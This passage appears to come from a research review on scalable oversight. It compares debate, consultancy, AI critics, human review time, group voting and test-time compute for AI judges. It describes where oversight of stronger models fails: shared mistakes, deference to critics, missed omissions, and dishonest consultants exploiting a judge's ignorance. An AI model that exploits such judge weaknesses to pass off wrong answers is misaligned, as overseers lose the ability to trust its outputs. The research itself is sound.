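| Correct after debate | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Correct after consultancy | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average turns, debate | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| Average turns, consultancy | 7.4 | 8.1 |

Both wrong judgments after debates in the first pilot were about the base 3 program. With ten sessions in each condition, a single judgment changes the score by 10 percentage points, so these results can't show that consultancy works better than debate. The average confidence figures also imply that the consultant argued for the wrong answer in only two of the ten sessions in the second pilot, so a judge who always agreed with it would have scored 80%.

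The judges made little use of the search engine, averaging about two searches or fewer per session in most conditions. Some searched for just a variable's name, a label made up by the programmer, without realising that it has no meaning outside the program. More time would hardly have helped them until they knew what to search for.

The researchers stopped the project because the AI models argued too badly. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo defended wrong answers with vague talk of abstract or metaphorical meanings. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which replaced it in the second pilot, sometimes refused to argue for a wrong answer or switched sides. Harder programs reduced this problem, but then the models arguing for the right answer made too many mistakes as well. The researchers don't treat the pilots as evidence against debate, because non-coders could see through a dishonest consultant so easily that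 the experiment didn't recreate the situation it was meant to study, in which an AI system can exploit what its judge doesn't know.

### Reviewers who take as long as they need

Two experiments at OpenAI let people take their time over a review and then added AI-written criticism. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, labellers looked for flaws in summaries of stories and articles. They had no time limit and were told to spend long enough to cover all possible criticisms at least 90% of the time. Some summaries contained a flaw planted by another labeller. Labellers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time when they had eight AI-written criticisms to consider, which took them only slightly longer.

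These reviewers could have kept looking, but they stopped with most of the planted flaws still undetected. They didn't have to read more of the original text than they needed, and may have misjudged how much that was. The AI's suggestions pointed them to problems they would otherwise have missed. The suggestions don't seem to have made them careless, since the people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the criticisms made with AI help to be valid, and 73% of those made without it.

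*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared how well people and models find bugs in code. The human reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' experience programming in Python. They could run the code and consult manuals, and they took a median of about 50 minutes per review. Even so, they caught fewer planted bugs than either ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code. The people who planted the bugs had tried to choose ones that an AI critic would sometimes miss, which should have put the models at a disadvantage.

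McAleese and colleagues give three main reasons for the human reviewers' poor results. The most important was the reviewers' smaller number of comments, followed by their lack of specialist knowledge, for instance of particular Python libraries, and the difficulty of some of the bugs. A longer review might produce more comments, but even with more time, a reviewer who doesn't suspect that a library behaves unusually has no reason to check its manual.

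Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did. The researchers also ran CriticGPT on training data that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a human who read its criticism agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. A second reviewer without AI help rated answers from the same data that poorly 6% of the time. This comparison favors CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only the answers it had flagged as faulty, while the 6% covers flagged and unflagged answers alike.

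### Review time in everyday programming

AI reviewers have since become part of ordinary software work. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe one that automatically reviews every proposed code change at OpenAI. They want each comment to be worth the time a person spends checking it, which they express as

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

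Suppose that catching a real bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes ten minutes and a false alarm wastes another five. A comment with a 50% chance of being right saves 30 − 10 − 2.5 = 17.5 minutes on average. One with a 10% chance loses 8.5 minutes. Trębacz and colleagues therefore made their reviewer more selective and accepted that it would miss some bugs. Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. The researchers warn, however, that teams may mistake a review without comments for a guarantee of safety.

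AI help can also give reviewers more to check. In a randomised trial at Meta, described in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), some reviewers saw AI-written fixes based on their comments. They spent 5.5% longer looking at each change, apparently because they felt responsible for checking the fix too. The increase disappeared when the fixes were collapsed for reviewers and shown in full only to the code's author. The trial measured how long reviews took, so it doesn't show whether the extra time helped reviewers catch more bugs.

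Reviewers also divide their time differently when AI has written the code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 people ranked eight review activities by how much time each took. For AI-written code, running the program moved up by about one place on average, and writing feedback moved down by almost as much. Running a program can reveal a fault in a line that the reviewer doesn't understand, but only if she tries an input that triggers it and knows what the output should be.

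Reviewers may be giving each line less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects and found that people were making fewer comments per thousand lines, whether or not the changes had traceable AI involvement. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, since reviewers have less to say about cleaner code. But in the CriticGPT experiment, people missed bugs mainly because they made fewer comments.

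## More sessions, more practice and more people

A company that can pay for twenty hours of non-expert work on a question can spread those hours over several weeks, or hire twenty people for one hour each, instead of having one person do all the work in one sitting. This might help because an evaluator gets used to the task, learns something about the subject, or is one of several people whose mistakes cancel out. All three effects raise scores, so they are easy to confuse, but they have different limits.

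### Getting used to the task

Practice alone has brought small gains. In Parrish and colleagues' single-round debates, judges were about 4 points more accurate on their last tasks than on their first. In Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment, accuracy rose by 0.7 points between the first and second halves of the work with the assistant, and three of the eight participants did not improve.

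Neither gain amounts to learning a field. A judge can learn to search a story quickly, or which of an assistant's claims to distrust, and use that on the next question, but the facts of one story don't help her with another. Bowman and colleagues didn't expect the feedback after each question to teach people anything reusable about the material, because the questions were so varied. Finding out what a negative covenant is, for example, only helps a participant who gets another question on property law.

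An experiment could separate the effect of getting used to the task from the effect of learning the subject. Laypeople would work through a hundred questions on contract law over several weeks, then answer new questions on contract law and on surgery. Getting used to the task should raise both scores. If they had also learned some law, their contract law score should rise more.

### Eight weeks of practice without a teacher

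The novices in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* had far more time to learn than the people in any experiment described so far. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, or 156 hours, and 128 of the 153 participants attended at least 35 sessions. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. Their only instruction was safety training and a lesson on using AI models.

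Weeks of practice were enough for many novices to learn one part of the core sequence, but only nine people completed all of it. 55.3% of those with only the internet and 68.8% of those with AI models succeeded at growing cells.

The trial varied access to AI and gave both groups the same number of sessions, so it can't show how many people would have finished in four weeks or in sixteen. Laboratory work also requires manual skill, which judging a written answer does not. But twenty hours of lay work cost about as much as an hour of a lawyer's time, and 156 hours is nearly eight times as long. If learning a subject without a teacher takes that long, it is only worthwhile for an evaluator who will judge many answers in the same field.

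### Ten minutes each

Perhaps nobody has to learn the whole subject if many people can each handle a small part of the problem. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, studied whether people could solve hard problems by dividing them into pieces that someone could work on without understanding the rest. It called this idea *factored cognition*.

Goldhaber and Evans, in *Solving math problems by relay*, describe an experiment that Ought ran from September to November 2018. In it, 103 volunteer programmers worked on mathematical puzzles that have to be solved with code, such as counting the ways to write 100 as a sum of smaller whole numbers. The first player had ten minutes to make notes in a shared document and write code. The next player, who had seen none of this before, then took over for ten minutes, and so on until someone computed the right answer.

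In the relay, the players started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them (an average of 72 minutes each) and solved four. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem, so the players probably put about that much work into many of them. Goldhaber and Evans are cautious about this comparison because they didn't have anyone solve the same problems alone under controlled conditions. The players were also inexperienced at this way of working, and only 25 of the problems had a chain of more than five people.

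Players spent much of their time catching up on earlier players' work. One player recalled, in a comment on *Solving math problems by relay*, that he sometimes opened a ten-page document with no clear next step and needed his whole ten minutes to read it. He made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. On another problem, 41 people in a row failed to correct a mistake in a single line of code. They had nearly seven hours between them, but none had enough time to understand the program and find the mistake.

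Suppose a problem needs 40 minutes of useful work, and each new player spends six minutes catching up. A ten-minute turn leaves four useful minutes, so the group needs ten people and 100 minutes. With half-hour turns, two people could finish in 52 minutes. If the notes grow until they take ten minutes to read, a ten-minute turn leaves no time for useful work, so the group will never finish, however many people join.

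The same problem arises when one person returns to her own work after a break. The player compared the relay to picking up an old project and having to work out what he had already tried. Someone who spends ten minutes every evening on the San Jose lease may get less done in a week than in one uninterrupted hour, unless she ends each session by writing a note such as "check whether California follows the receipt rule".

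Ought also tried dividing questions into a tree of sub-questions, and participants from AI research organisations usually had 90 seconds for each piece. According to Ought (2018), this method took at least one to two hours on reading questions that one person could answer in five to ten minutes. The sessions lasted an hour, so the participants solved only a few. The researchers thought participants would have solved many of the rest with more total time. They also found that the short limits made people frantic, and came to prefer limiting how many characters each person could read and write.

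### When a vote beats a longer look

People can also work on the same question separately and then combine their answers, so no one has to hand over unfinished work. Whether this works better than giving one person all the time depends on whether the people make the same mistakes.

In the earlier arithmetic, *m* is the average strength of a hint, *s* the chance error in each hint and *b* the evaluator's misunderstanding. Suppose *n* people work for *t* minutes each and pool their hints. If they all share the same misunderstanding, their accuracy is

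accuracy = Φ(*m* / √(*s*²/(*nt*) + *b*²))

This is exactly what one person would achieve in *nt* minutes. But if each person has a separate misunderstanding, these partly cancel too:

accuracy = Φ(*m* / √(*s*²/(*nt*) + *b*²/*n*))

The table uses the same invented values as before (*m* = 0.1, *s* = 1, *b* = 0.2).

| Total time | One person, or a group with a shared misunderstanding | People with separate misunderstandings, 25 minutes each |
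|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 64% | 64% (one person) |
| 100 minutes | 67% | 76% (four people) |
| 400 minutes | 69% | 92% (sixteen people) |

Sixteen people with separate misunderstandings do much better than one person who works sixteen times as long, because the group can outvote each member's mistakes. If all sixteen have the same misunderstanding as that person, they do no better. If the hints mislead everyone, a larger group is more likely to be wrong.

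Bowman and colleagues combined the answers of the four people who worked on each set of questions. They multiplied the probabilities the four gave each option and picked the option with the highest product. Someone who was only guessing therefore had no influence, while someone nearly certain had a lot.

| | Average person | Vote of four |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, alone | 57.2% | 66.0% |
| MMLU, with the assistant | 75.4% | 78.0% |
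| QuALITY in five minutes, alone | 48.6% | 50.0% |
| QuALITY in five minutes, with the assistant | 76.8% | 86.0% |

Voting raised the unaided MMLU score by almost 9 points, probably because different people knew different things. If one person remembered some property law and the other three were guessing, her answer won. The participants had no time limit and couldn't look anything up, so giving one of them four times as long probably wouldn't have helped as much.

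Voting hardly helped the hurried readers of QuALITY stories. All four had skimmed the same long text for five minutes each, and if none of them had found the decisive paragraph, combining their answers could not make up for it. They had probably also fallen for the same tempting wrong options. It would have been much better to give all twenty minutes to one person, who could then have read the whole story.

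With the assistant, the pattern was reversed, and voting added 9 points on QuALITY but less than 3 on MMLU. This is possibly because the four people answering an MMLU question all relied on the same model, so they could all pick up the same false fact. People answering a QuALITY question could check the model's claims against the story, so they may have shared fewer mistakes. Each condition had only 100 questions, so part of the difference may be luck.

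A vote can also make a group too confident. Suppose four people each give the same option an 80% chance and split the rest equally among the other three options. Each person then favours that option over any other by 12 to 1. Multiplying these odds gives more than 20,000 to 1, which would be justified only if the four had reached their views independently. Agreement is weaker evidence when the evaluators all consulted the same source. With the assistant, the vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the MMLU questions, but was right on only 81% of those.

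### Pooling judgments about parts of an argument

Ought found that it needed votes when it began dividing the evaluation of answers among judges. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes experiments in which a judge decided which of two experts was answering honestly about a music review. The experts had read the review, but the judge could read at most 650 characters. She could ask both experts up to six questions. For each question, another judge decided which reply was honest, asking further questions if necessary.

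One of these trees of questions grew for more than two months without producing an answer. By then it contained 42 sub-questions, and 22 people had worked on it in 195 assignments. The researchers then changed the rules so that the experts followed only the most interesting branch, much as debaters follow a single line of argument.

Even skilled judges sometimes misread a question, and these mistakes add up in a large tree. If a judge is right 95% of the time and the final answer depends on all 42 sub-questions, there is only a 12% chance of getting them all right. Having three judges vote on each sub-question raises the chance to 74% if their errors are independent, but it triples the work in a process that was already too slow. Ought concluded that it needed to combine several people's answers, and that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

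In a later experiment, Ought (2020) had experts write claims about film reviews and support them with quotations and smaller claims. Another expert chose quotations to rebut those claims. Judges saw only one step of an argument at a time and estimated how likely it was to hold. Each step in the longest arguments got about seven or eight judgments. An argument failed if any of its steps failed.

This procedure was right 55% of the time with the claim alone, 65% with the claim and quotations, and 69% with smaller claims as well. But the researchers chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the results, separately for each length of argument. Under other rules, accuracy on the longest arguments fell as low as 55%. There were only 49 arguments, so it's unclear whether adding the smaller claims helped.

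The best rule for combining judges' estimates on the longest arguments gave almost all the weight to the most sceptical judge of each step. Judges disagreed widely, but they tended to believe what they read, and their average estimate was usually above 50% even for false claims. Averaging the estimates would have kept this shared tendency.

The judges also tended to miss the same kind of problem. Under one of the rules, the procedure accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases the judges had failed to notice that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world. The supporting claims showed that he was excited about the film spreading and that it had political content, but he was excited about its artistic view of history, not its politics. The opposing expert could reply only with quotations, and no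 quotation showed that the evidence was missing. More judges answering the same question would probably have made the same mistake.

### Months of argument about the future

The judges in those experiments worked separately and saw very little. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, instead gave people months to read and argue with one another in a tournament on threats to humanity. The participants were specialists in those threats and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Both groups gave probabilities, explained them, and could earn money by persuading others.

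According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median specialist's final estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 6%, and the median superforecaster's was 1%. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion didn't materially move either group towards the other.

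Four months can pass with little real discussion. One participant wrote in a comment on the announcement that feedback from others often took more than a week. By then, he had forgotten his reasoning and had to rely on his notes. A single forecast about pandemics had taken him about 90 minutes.

A smaller project the next year recorded how many hours participants spent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 11 people sceptical about the danger from AI and 11 concerned about it spent eight weeks looking for the causes of their disagreement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all of the concerned group were specialists. Both groups read background material, wrote to each other and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

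| Median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |

The gap shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimate. Many participants said the project's arguments weren't why they changed their estimates. Each group could summarise the other's arguments accurately, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap well. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups started from different assumptions, which can persist through 80 hours of reading. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. The concerned group started from the fact that many species died out after a more intelligent one arrived.

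These results can't show that the time was wasted, because nobody knows which group is closer to the truth. Many participants had probably heard the main arguments before, and people who have already weighed an argument have little reason to change their minds when they hear it again. Complete novices might have changed their minds much more.

Accuracy is easier to assess for the tournament's short-term questions, 38 of which had known answers by 2025. They covered subjects such as renewable energy and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters were about as accurate as specialists forecasting in their own fields. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical tournament participant. That gap doesn't measure the effect of time, because the superforecasters had been selected for skill and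 could read the specialists' reasoning.

Pooling the participants' forecasts improved accuracy without anyone having to work longer. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which is like moving from the middle of the group to the top sixth.

But a median can't correct a mistake that most people make in the same direction. Both groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7% chance and specialists a 24.6% chance to what happened on four tests of AI ability. For one of these, gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did. Across all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that the pooled forecasts were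 more accurate than a simple formula that extended current trends.

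## What the human results imply for AI judges with more compute

Companies often have AI models, not people, judge the answers of other AI models, because the answers arrive faster than people can read them. An AI judge gets more test-time compute instead of more hours, and can spend it on longer reasoning, repeated attempts or web searches. The human experiments suggest an argument about how much this will help:

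1. A weaker AI judge with more compute is like a non-expert with more time.
2. The same kinds of gap limit both of them.
3. So extra compute will fail the judge wherever extra time fails people.

The conclusion depends on two premises, and each is only partly true. Compute differs from time in ways that mostly favour the AI judge. Human and AI judges have similar gaps when they haven't seen a text they need. Their gaps are less similar when they lack expertise, because a weak model usually knows more than a layperson but may make the same mistakes as the model it judges.

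### How compute differs from time

A layperson judging a lease dispute may never have heard of an option contract, but a weak AI judge usually has some knowledge of the subject, because a language model's training text covers contract law, surgery and even some obscure fields. The weak judge uses this knowledge unreliably. It also doesn't tire, and unlike a person paid 15 cents per question, it has no financial reason to rush.

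Experimenters can control how long a model actually reasons, whereas with people they can set only the time allowed. They can shorten a model's reasoning by cutting it off and making the model answer, or lengthen it by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model is about to finish.

More reasoning can eventually lower accuracy. In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), accuracy in one test rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as average reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens (pieces of text slightly shorter than a word), but fell to 70.3% at nearly 16,000 tokens. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) puts the turning point at around 7,000 tokens. Beyond that, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The turning point came sooner on easier problems.

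No human experiment described so far made people think for forty times as long as a short attempt, so people might show the same decline. But adding "Wait" may also suggest to the model that its answer is wrong, as asking a person "Are you sure?" can. And these models were answering questions rather than judging answers.

### Longer reasoning by the same judge

AI judges gain most from extra compute when checking worked solutions, which contain everything the judge needs. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) tested whether judges could find the first wrong step, if any, in 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems. Their F1 score fell if they missed an error, picked the wrong step or marked a correct solution as wrong.

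| Judge | One pass | Vote of eight passes | Each step checked separately | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

A typical solution has seven or eight steps, so checking each one separately takes about as much compute as eight passes over the whole solution. Combining step-by-step checks with repeated passes takes about sixty runs of the model instead of one. With sixty runs, the smallest judge closed 91% of the gap between its own single pass and a single pass by the 32B version, which is more than four times its size. The larger judge's lead was 21 points when each made a single pass and 9 points when both got the extra compute. The weaker judge therefore gained more, whereas splitting up programs helped human experts and non-experts equally.

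The gains came mainly on hard problems. With step-by-step checking, the 32B DeepSeek judge's score rose from 67.7 to 75.0 on the hardest set and fell from 83.9 to 80.3 on the easiest. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) likewise found that reasoning helped judges most in subjects that demand a lot of it, and that larger models had less room to improve.

More compute did not help every judge. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave judges a reference solution and asked them to pass or fail 200 proofs. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human graders 84.0% of the time at both its default setting and high effort, though high effort cost four times as much. Failing every proof would have scored 71.5%. More effort made a large difference to a cheaper model, GPT-OSS-120B. Because Gemini had the reference solution in its prompt, it was in a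 similar position to a person who has already read the whole story and gets another hour to answer.

A judge that is already very accurate also has little to gain from more compute. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges classified answers with 96.4% accuracy at low effort and 96.5% at their default effort.

More effort can make an AI judge better at one part of its job and worse at another. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) had AI judges review the work of agents that operate computers. One judge's average over four measures rose from 78.4 at low effort to 81.5 at high effort. But with more effort, two models generally got worse at judging whether an agent's next goal was feasible, apparently because longer reasoning led them to overestimate what was possible.

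Ought's human judges often failed to notice that key evidence was missing from an argument, and longer reasoning doesn't seem to fix this problem in models. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested whether a judge could detect omissions in clinical notes. On 38 pairs of notes, the judge scored 0.828 without reasoning and 0.813 with a medium amount, where 0.5 is chance. Splitting the task into two stages had improved the judge's results, but adding reasoning didn't improve them further.

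### When the judge lacks the text

The analogy with people works best for access gaps, where the judge can't see information it needs. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an AI assistant that searched for the cost of adding a second floor to a house and replied that the passages it had found didn't give enough information. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

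A judge that saw only the reply could not have detected the mistake by reasoning, because the same reply would have been correct if the passages had contained no prices. A judge that reasons longer can work out more of what its input implies, but it can't distinguish two situations in which it sees the same input.

Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on a collection of factual claims, with and without the source documents. They averaged the share of faulty claims that a judge flagged and the share of sound claims it accepted, so guessing would score 50%. The judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the documents and between 77.5% and 79.5% with them. The judges' prices differed at least tenfold, but using a much more expensive judge raised the score by about two points, compared with about twenty for providing the right document.

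In another test, the judge found 98% as many errors with only the most relevant 11% of the source as it did with the full source. Human readers who were short on time also did better when someone pointed them to the right lines of a story.

More rounds of feedback from a badly informed judge made models' work worse. Kumar and colleagues had models revise their work using feedback from a judge that had not seen the instructions. The share of requirements the work met fell from 84% to 70% after one revision, and fell again with further rounds. Telling the models to revise, with no feedback, raised it to 87%.

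### When the judge can search

A judge with a search engine can find information that wasn't in its prompt. *SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025) compared the same AI judges with and without web search as they checked answers to general-knowledge questions. It measured their agreement with human graders on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Searching raised GPT-4o mini's agreement from 0.38 to 0.70 when it judged its own answers to questions that require combining several facts. On easier trivia questions, searching made little difference.

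Without searches, the judges tended to accept wrong answers. They sometimes accepted a claim that contradicted the answer they gave when asked the question themselves. Confirmation bias can also lead people to accept wrong answers, and one cause is that people checking an AI's answer often search for terms they found in it. The procedure avoided this by basing the judges' first search only on the question.

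*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) let AI judges search only when they were unsure, and decline to give a verdict if they were still unsure afterwards. The researchers set the required confidence so that at most about 20% of verdicts would be wrong. On one set of factual questions, a small judge, Qwen3-8B, could give verdicts on 7% of the answers without searching and 82% with it. When the answers came from a much larger model, the share it could judge rose only from 22% to 47%. Searching made the judge less certain in 14% to 29% of cases.

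These gains are much larger than the four points laypeople gained by searching for a diagnosis, but the questions are also more like those about football matches, where anyone who finds the right page can understand it. Law seems harder. *CaseFacts* (2026) compared the same model with and without web search on claims about US Supreme Court decisions. The model's verdicts were about as accurate either way, but the evidence it cited scored worse with search, partly because the scoring penalised citing cases outside a fixed list.

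### Mistakes the judge shares with the model it judges

Searching doesn't help much if the judge can't understand what it finds. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a judge without a reference answer, rubric or outside evidence has to solve the question itself to grade it. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports a result that fits this hypothesis. When the researchers removed the official answers, grading collapsed on questions that could only be checked against them, but held up on mathematics and civics questions whose answers the judges could work out.

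Suppose a strong model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A weaker judge can solve 60 of those 80 and none of the other 20. The judge accepts the model's answer only if it matches the judge's own.

| | Judge makes different mistakes | Judge repeats 15 of the 20 mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 60 of 80 | 60 of 80 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 20 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Correct verdicts | 80% | 65% |
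| Correct verdicts if longer reasoning solves 10 more of the 80 | 90% | 75% |

Longer reasoning raises accuracy by ten points in both columns, but the judge in the second column still rejects only five of the 20 wrong answers. Someone who looked only at its accuracy would miss that it was no better at catching the strong model's mistakes. Shared mistakes set a limit that more time can't raise, as the misunderstanding *b* did in the earlier arithmetic.

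AI judges share many mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined seven panels of judges. In at least five, even the two judges that agreed least with each other agreed more closely than any judge did with the correct labels. This pattern persisted when the judges ran at high reasoning effort.

Judges also rejected a smaller share of wrong answers when those answers came from stronger models, according to *Variation in Verification* (2025). On reasoning problems in ordinary language, both a weak and a strong judge caught fewer than half of the strongest model's errors.

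### People and models judging the same debates

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues, reports one of the few experiments that put people and AI judges through the same task. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about subjects such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards. A person can read a full debate in less than two and a half minutes.

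Carro and colleagues divided 507 people among five conditions, and each person judged one topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy didn't help; accuracy was 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, so chance could explain the nine-point difference between their final scores. The debate group also started below 50%, so random guessing on the second attempt would have raised its accuracy to about 50%. In two other groups, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3% after people read debates but before they discussed them. A gain of about 10 points therefore seems a better estimate than 16.

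Carro and colleagues also calculated how accurate small groups would have been if they had voted. With votes weighted by confidence, the groups' accuracy would have risen from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% afterwards. Weighting made sense because confident people were right more often. After a debate, people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for everyone. Group discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after.

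The results for AI judges were mixed. The table shows results for the commercial models, first with no special instructions and then with an assigned belief about the topic. This belief was false in half of the runs.

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate | Before, with assigned belief | After, with assigned belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 51.5% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 52.5% | 53.8% |
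| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 50.3% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 53.8% | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 52.3% | 50.8% |

Without assigned beliefs, only the rise for GPT-5.2 was statistically significant. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be chance.

These models scored so high at the start that they weren't really non-experts, and the different starting points make the gains hard to compare. GPT-5.2 improved by less than 6 points, but that closed 37% of its gap to a perfect score, compared with 28% for the people in the debate condition. Debate may therefore have helped this model as much as it helped people, although the 37% comes from only about 11 extra correct verdicts in 200.

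Assigning beliefs to the models lowered their starting scores to about 50% but didn't remove what they had learned in training. A model instructed to believe that supersonic aircraft don't exist can still draw on text about Concorde. The model also had instructions to answer from its assigned viewpoint and to revise that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so its final answer may show which instruction it followed rather than whether the debate informed it.

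The capability gap was also narrow, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that most of the commercial judges may have been too close to Opus 4.5 to benefit. But a wider gap doesn't guarantee a benefit. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, while people, who presumably knew least about the topics, improved. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. A model that already has the facts but misjudges arguments may gain little from reading more arguments.

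Adding judges helped the models less than it helped people. Expanding panels from three to seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 made no significant difference, but the researchers had given the majority a false belief in half of the panels, so votes were bound to do badly there. The researchers also tested panels of seven judges with varied personas and models picked at random from a pool of five. Discussing their answers improved these panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, but did not improve panels of identical models. The researchers varied models and personas together, so either could explain the benefit.

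### A critic that outperforms the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) proposes a more specific test of whether a debate will help. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of repeating them.

They tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed an answer, a second copy agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. The judge could see the whole problem, so there was no access gap. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an update by the same researchers, added mathematics.

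Judges were scored by macro-F1, which averages a score for recognising right answers and another for recognising wrong ones. A judge that accepted every answer from Claude Opus 4.6 would be right 60.8% of the time but score only 0.378.

| Task | Stronger model and judge | Answer alone | With the proposer's defence | With a critic as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
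| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

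The critic added 14 to 16 points on both logic pairings and on the strongest code pairing, although a simpler prompt halved the code gain to about 7 points. In those three pairings, the critic classified answers better than the judge did alone. In the other two code pairings, the critic and judge were about equally good at classifying answers, and adding the critic made no difference.

A large gap in ability between judge and critic can therefore be useful. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles itself, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5%, yet Flash became a much better judge with Pro's criticism. But Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairings in the original paper, and the ones that benefited were also the most capable, so the critic's advantage may not have caused the improvement.

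In mathematics, all three judges scored 7 to 11 points lower when they read the proposer's defence than when they saw only the answer. For two of them, adding the critic recovered only some or most of the loss. A person who keeps talking to an adviser committed to a wrong answer runs a similar risk of being misled by hearing only one side.

The researchers also tried using more compute on the same kinds of argument. Adding a second consultant did not make consultancy work as well as debate on code. Rebuttals had no measurable benefit either. On the pairings where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. This is better evidence on the value of extra rounds than the human debate experiments, though only for AI judges.

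Even the judges that benefited from a critic may have mostly deferred to it, since their scores ended up within 3 points of the critic's. On code, Qwen3.5-35B's recall (roughly, the share of cases it got right) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Harder questions probably explain part of the difference, because both the critic and the judge would be more likely to get them wrong. The gpt-oss judge worked through the problem itself in at least 67% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in no more than 31% with one. People under time pressure relied on AI advice in much the same way, although this judge had no deadline.

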